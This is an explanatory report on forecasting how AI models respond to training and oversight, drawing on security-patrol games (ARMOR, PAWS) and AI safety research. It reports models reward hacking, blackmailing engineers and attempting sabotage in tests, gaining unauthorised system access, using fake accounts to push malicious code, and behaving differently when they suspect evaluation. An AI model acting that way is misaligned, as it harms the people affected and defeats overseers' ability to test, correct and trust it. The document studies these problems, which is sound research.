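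Their best forecaster combines four numbers. Two come from a language model that reads the dataset and rates how consistently it encourages the failure and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour in general. The other two are how often that failure appeared after earlier fine-tuning and how often the target model already shows it. They fitted the combination on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger models with new datasets.

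For a pair of cases, one in which the failure increased and one in which it didn't, the forecaster gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Leading language models did so 48% to 65% of the time when asked directly for a forecast, and models predicting their own behaviour did so 45% of the time. The forecaster also beat language models that were given the results of training weaker models on the same data, so those results were less useful here than a careful reading of the data.

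The probabilities were only modestly more accurate than a simple guess. Their average squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.17 for always predicting 22%, the approximate share of test cases that were failures. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, models usually gave fewer misaligned multiple-choice answers, but the benefit in longer conversations was within the margin of error. All the training was supervised, on datasets of 1,000 examples.

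Predicting the size of a change is even harder. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a model's internal activations over the training data, then add this average to its activations while it answers test questions. They tested the method on datasets that look harmless but shift a model's preferences, for example towards naming Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader. The method took roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

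| Preference (Qwen3-14B) | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close, the third gets only the direction right, and the fourth is completely wrong. The comparison may also overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result. A forecaster would have to choose the strength before knowing the outcome.

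The first step of fine-tuning can sometimes predict the effect of the rest. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on narrow datasets such as insecure code. A first-order estimate from the model before fine-tuning predicted how far training would move a measure of misalignment, with a correlation of about 0.79. The correlation was just as strong after 20 steps as after 375, so in this case using a short horizon did not weaken the prediction. But the correlation is across groups of test items within the same training run, and an overseer choosing between rules needs to compare whole runs.

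### Forecasting behaviour from rewards

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) predicts what reinforcement learning would do under a new reward by combining models already trained on other rewards. It starts from the earlier formula for a fully trained policy with a KL penalty. The reward is in the exponent of that formula, so adding two old rewards multiplies their effects on each response's probability.

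Suppose a model is equally likely to give answers A and B. Training on one reward makes A four times as likely as B, and training on another makes A half as likely as B. Training on the sum of the two rewards should then make A twice as likely as B, a probability of 67%. For other rewards, Hamidieh and colleagues score a sample of responses and find the weights that best reproduce the new reward from the changes in the models already trained. They then measure the fit on held-out responses to get a coverage score, which the overseer can use to tell when those models are unlikely to predict the new training well.

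In tests on small language models, mostly with 0.6 billion parameters, the combined models recovered most of the reward gained by actual training when the new reward was a mixture of old ones. The errors were often no larger than the difference between two training runs. On mathematics problems, the method predicted accuracy and answer length. It addresses a problem closer to an overseer's than data attribution does, because the reward itself changes. However, the sample of responses comes from existing models. If none of them has ever produced a particular exploit, training on the new reward could still produce it, even when the coverage score is high.

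Other researchers try to forecast the exploits themselves. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) starts from how often a language-model judge accepts a worthless answer and how often the policy already produces one, both measured before training. Deng and colleagues use earlier runs to forecast when cheating will take over in a new run, given that run's whole training recipe.

An overseer can also make predictions after training has begun. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a probe that tests a model during reinforcement learning for signs that it will later exploit its reward. Models that exploited the reward less than 5% of the time but scored high on the probe averaged 37% 20 steps later. Models that were already at 15% to 30% but scored low on the probe averaged only 25%. This warning comes too late to guide the choice of the original reward, but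 it could give the overseer time to stop the run or change the reward before the exploit becomes frequent.

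## Observations of deployed systems

Security patrols have the longest record of using rules chosen for how people are expected to respond to them. Since 2007, police and park rangers have used Stackelberg games to decide where to patrol against people who can watch them and adapt. AI companies also change their training because they expect a model to learn something unwanted, but their published accounts describe trial and error more than prediction.

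### Checkpoints at an airport

Los Angeles International Airport has more roads and terminals than its police can watch. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues describe ARMOR, a program that began scheduling vehicle checkpoints there in August 2007 and dog patrols that November. ARMOR treats the police as the leader and assumes that an attacker watches long enough to learn how often each road has a checkpoint, then either attacks the road with the best expected payoff or stays away.

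The police don't know who might attack, so the model includes several types of attacker. Let xᵢ be the probability of checkpoint arrangement i, and pₗ the probability that the attacker is of type l. ARMOR chooses the arrangement probabilities that maximise

Σₗ pₗ Σᵢ xᵢ Rₗ(i, jₗ(x)),

where jₗ(x) is the best response of type l to the whole schedule, and Rₗ is the resulting reward to the police.

The earlier security game with one guard and two targets shows the compromise this involves. Suppose A is worth 3 to 80% of attackers and 1 to the rest, while B is worth 1 to everyone. If the defender guards A 74% of the time, the first group attacks A and the second attacks B, for an average loss of 0.36. That is lower than the 0.50 from guarding each target half the time, but the defender does worse against the rarer type.

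Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, collected the evidence that ARMOR works. In the model, three dog units on ARMOR's schedule protect the terminals better than six on a uniformly random one. This comparison assumes that attackers respond perfectly and that their payoffs, which were estimated from interviews with experts, are correct. Some errors in these estimates seem harmless. When the researchers made successful attacks four times as bad for the police, the best schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed only slightly with two. Ties also mattered less than in the two-by-two game, since the average result hardly changed when indifferent attackers chose whatever was worst for the police.

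The researchers also tested ARMOR's schedules on people, who played pirates-and-treasure games for money. The players knew the payoffs, and their information about the defence ranged from none to the exact probabilities. The schedules beat uniform randomisation in every condition, often by a large margin.

The airport's own record is much weaker evidence. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms and led to at least four arrests, but nobody knows how many guns the old schedule would have found. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint all day and followed a fixed, repeating sequence. With ARMOR, they moved the checkpoints during the day, and a larger budget let them run several at once. Any improvement could have come entirely from the extra checkpoints or from being less predictable, rather than from the model of the attacker.

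### Why fitted models replaced the perfect attacker

People don't reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and they may misjudge how often a target is guarded. Even small mistakes by the attacker can leave the defender much worse off, because the best schedule against a perfect attacker tends to make that attacker almost indifferent between options, as in the two-by-two game.

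Quantal response is a common way to model such mistakes. The attacker chooses target j with probability

exp(λuⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λuₖ),

where uⱼ is the expected payoff from attacking j. With λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. Researchers can estimate λ from observed choices. (This is also the earlier formula for a language model trained with a KL penalty, if every response starts out equally likely and λ is 1/β.)

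In the two-target game where A is worth 3, setting λ to 5 changes the best schedule.

| Guard on A | Loss to a perfect attacker | Loss to an attacker with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 66% | 0.34 | 0.39 |

When the defender guards A 74% of the time, the attacker expects 0.78 from A and 0.74 from B, so it picks B 45% of the time, and B is usually unguarded. When the defender guards A only 66% of the time, the difference is large enough that the attacker picks A 86% of the time. Guarding A less therefore helps the defender by making the attacker more predictable. Taylor and colleagues report that strategies designed around people's actual weaknesses did better than ARMOR's against some of the human players.

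Poaching suits this approach better than terrorism because it happens often enough to provide data. *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers* (Yang, Ford and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) with Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Its model allows poachers to differ in how they make decisions, and rangers' records improve it over time. According to lecture slides on *Deploying PAWS* (2018), the first version divided a park into squares one kilometre wide and based each square's payoff on how many animals lived there. It treated poaching as a repeated Stackelberg game and used data from past patrols to plan new ones.

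Later versions of PAWS rely more on machine learning to predict which areas have a high risk of poaching, and compute patrol routes from the results. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) describes a 2019 patrol in Cambodia that followed PAWS's suggestions and found a wire snare set for a leopard. One snare is weak evidence of accuracy, since rangers also find snares without PAWS. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* reports larger field tests in Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok in Cambodia, where the predictions performed well. It also calculates from historical data that allowing for uncertainty in the predictions would let patrols detect 30% more snares on average.

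These tests check whether PAWS can tell where poachers are active. A leader also needs to know where poachers will go after the patrols move, which an accurate map of present risk may not show. If rangers clear the snares from one valley and the poachers move to the next, the patrol may not have saved any animals. Measuring how poachers respond would require changing patrols at random in some areas and monitoring those areas and their neighbours over the following months.

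### What rare attacks hide

Poaching data are sparse even in parks. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* mentions datasets with one recorded case of poaching for every 200 records without one. A program that always predicted "no poaching" would be right more than 99% of the time on such data but would be useless to a ranger.

Comparing two schedules is even harder. Suppose patrols find snares on 0.5% of visits, and a new schedule halves the true rate. Rangers would need about 9,400 visits under each schedule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, finds could have fallen either because poachers set fewer snares or because they hid them better.

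ARMOR has been in use since 2007, but its record provides little evidence about whether attackers respond as the model predicts, because airports are so rarely attacked. An airport that would average one attack every 20 years without ARMOR would have a 61% chance of going ten years without an attack even if it never used the system. Taylor and colleagues also consider deterrence generally impossible to measure directly, because nobody can count the attacks that would otherwise have happened.

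### Expected adaptation in the training of Claude

Developers of language models can observe their models as often as they like, and some have changed training because they expected the model to respond in a particular way. The clearest example is inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) proposes it for cases where the training signal rewards something unwanted and is hard to fix. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it before release, expecting the model to have learned to misbehave when asked instead of by default.

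A simple learner shows why this might work. Suppose a model gives reckless advice with probability q, and training on a reckless example raises the log-odds of such advice in proportion to 1 − q. If q is normally 1%, then 1 − q is 0.99. If an instruction to be reckless has already raised q to 90%, then 1 − q is only 0.10. The model then learns much less from the example, because the instruction already accounts for most of the behaviour.

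Researchers tested the idea in coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. After they gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, it learned to cheat on the tasks and then began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by attempting sabotage. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, Anthropic has confirmed that it uses inoculation prompting to train Claude. The percentages come from the experiment, so they don't show how much the technique has changed any released model.

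The method works, but its designers cannot fully explain why. Their original theory was that a model which cheats on instruction is still being obedient. In a discussion titled *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, a member of the project wrote that this was probably wrong. The new guess was that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training does not strengthen its tendency to cheat. Anthropic also reports that how strongly an instruction brings out a behaviour only roughly predicts how well it will inoculate, and that longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

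Another limit is that the instruction's wording may still trigger the unwanted behaviour after training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with an invented word, which the researchers train on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the behaviour. They delete the word from the model before release, so users can't type it.

Anthropic has published more detailed measurements of changes to its safety training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. They concluded that nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so it didn't prepare the models for tasks in which they act through software tools. They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing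 someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of similar situations in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations, with answers that also explain the model's values | 3% |
| A larger set of those answers | 1% |
| A small set of chats advising users on ethical dilemmas | 1% |

The first remedy barely helped, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. The advice chats were unlike the tests, yet they worked as well as the larger set of explained answers with about 1/28 as much text. But they worked only when Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles before being trained on them. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

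Kutasov and colleagues call several of these results surprising, including that giving a model unneeded tools during safety training improved its behavior in the tests. They found their best data by trying many versions and measuring the results, much as the controller in the solver-auditor experiment chose among reward profiles. This is a good way to improve a model, but it doesn't show that the developers could have predicted how the model would respond.

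Developers still learn about serious problems after the fact. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to two tendencies described in the company's earlier system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But Anthropic acknowledged in a later post that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI both temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after such incidents, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

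A search of Anthropic's publications on reward hacking and inoculation prompting, including material from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, found no report of a learning-aware leader method in production. The search did not cover OpenAI's or Google's system cards, or look specifically for Stackelberg or meta-gradient methods, and companies may use methods they don't publish. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are working on the underlying problem, though. They co-wrote Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

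### Behaviour under test

A developer that chooses rewards by their results relies on tests to show how the model responded. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that training against a monitor can teach a model to satisfy the monitor without making the intended change. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. So far they have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

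Models may also recognise when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but if it does, the behaviour seen in tests may not represent the response the overseer needs to predict.

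Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations but only 20% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 0.4% of evaluations and 8% of real tasks. Training that halved the 10% rate would lower the evaluation rate to 0.2%, but so would training that only made the model suspect a test in 98% of evaluations. The developer couldn't tell from the evaluation rate which change had helped.

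During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better when the researchers tested them. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

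Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, signals inside Mythos 5.2 connected an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. OpenAI reports a related habit in partly trained versions of several frontier models, which reason explicitly about what their grader wants without being prompted to.

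A model can also do well on a test without recognising that it is a test. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on situations resembling the blackmail tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. When they repeated this kind of training, it lowered the rate of misbehaviour on similar tests but did not reduce misalignment in separate audits.

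Records of real use would give a more representative sample of a model's behaviour. But serious misbehaviour is rare in these records, as poaching is in patrol data, and it may already have harmed someone by the time it appears.
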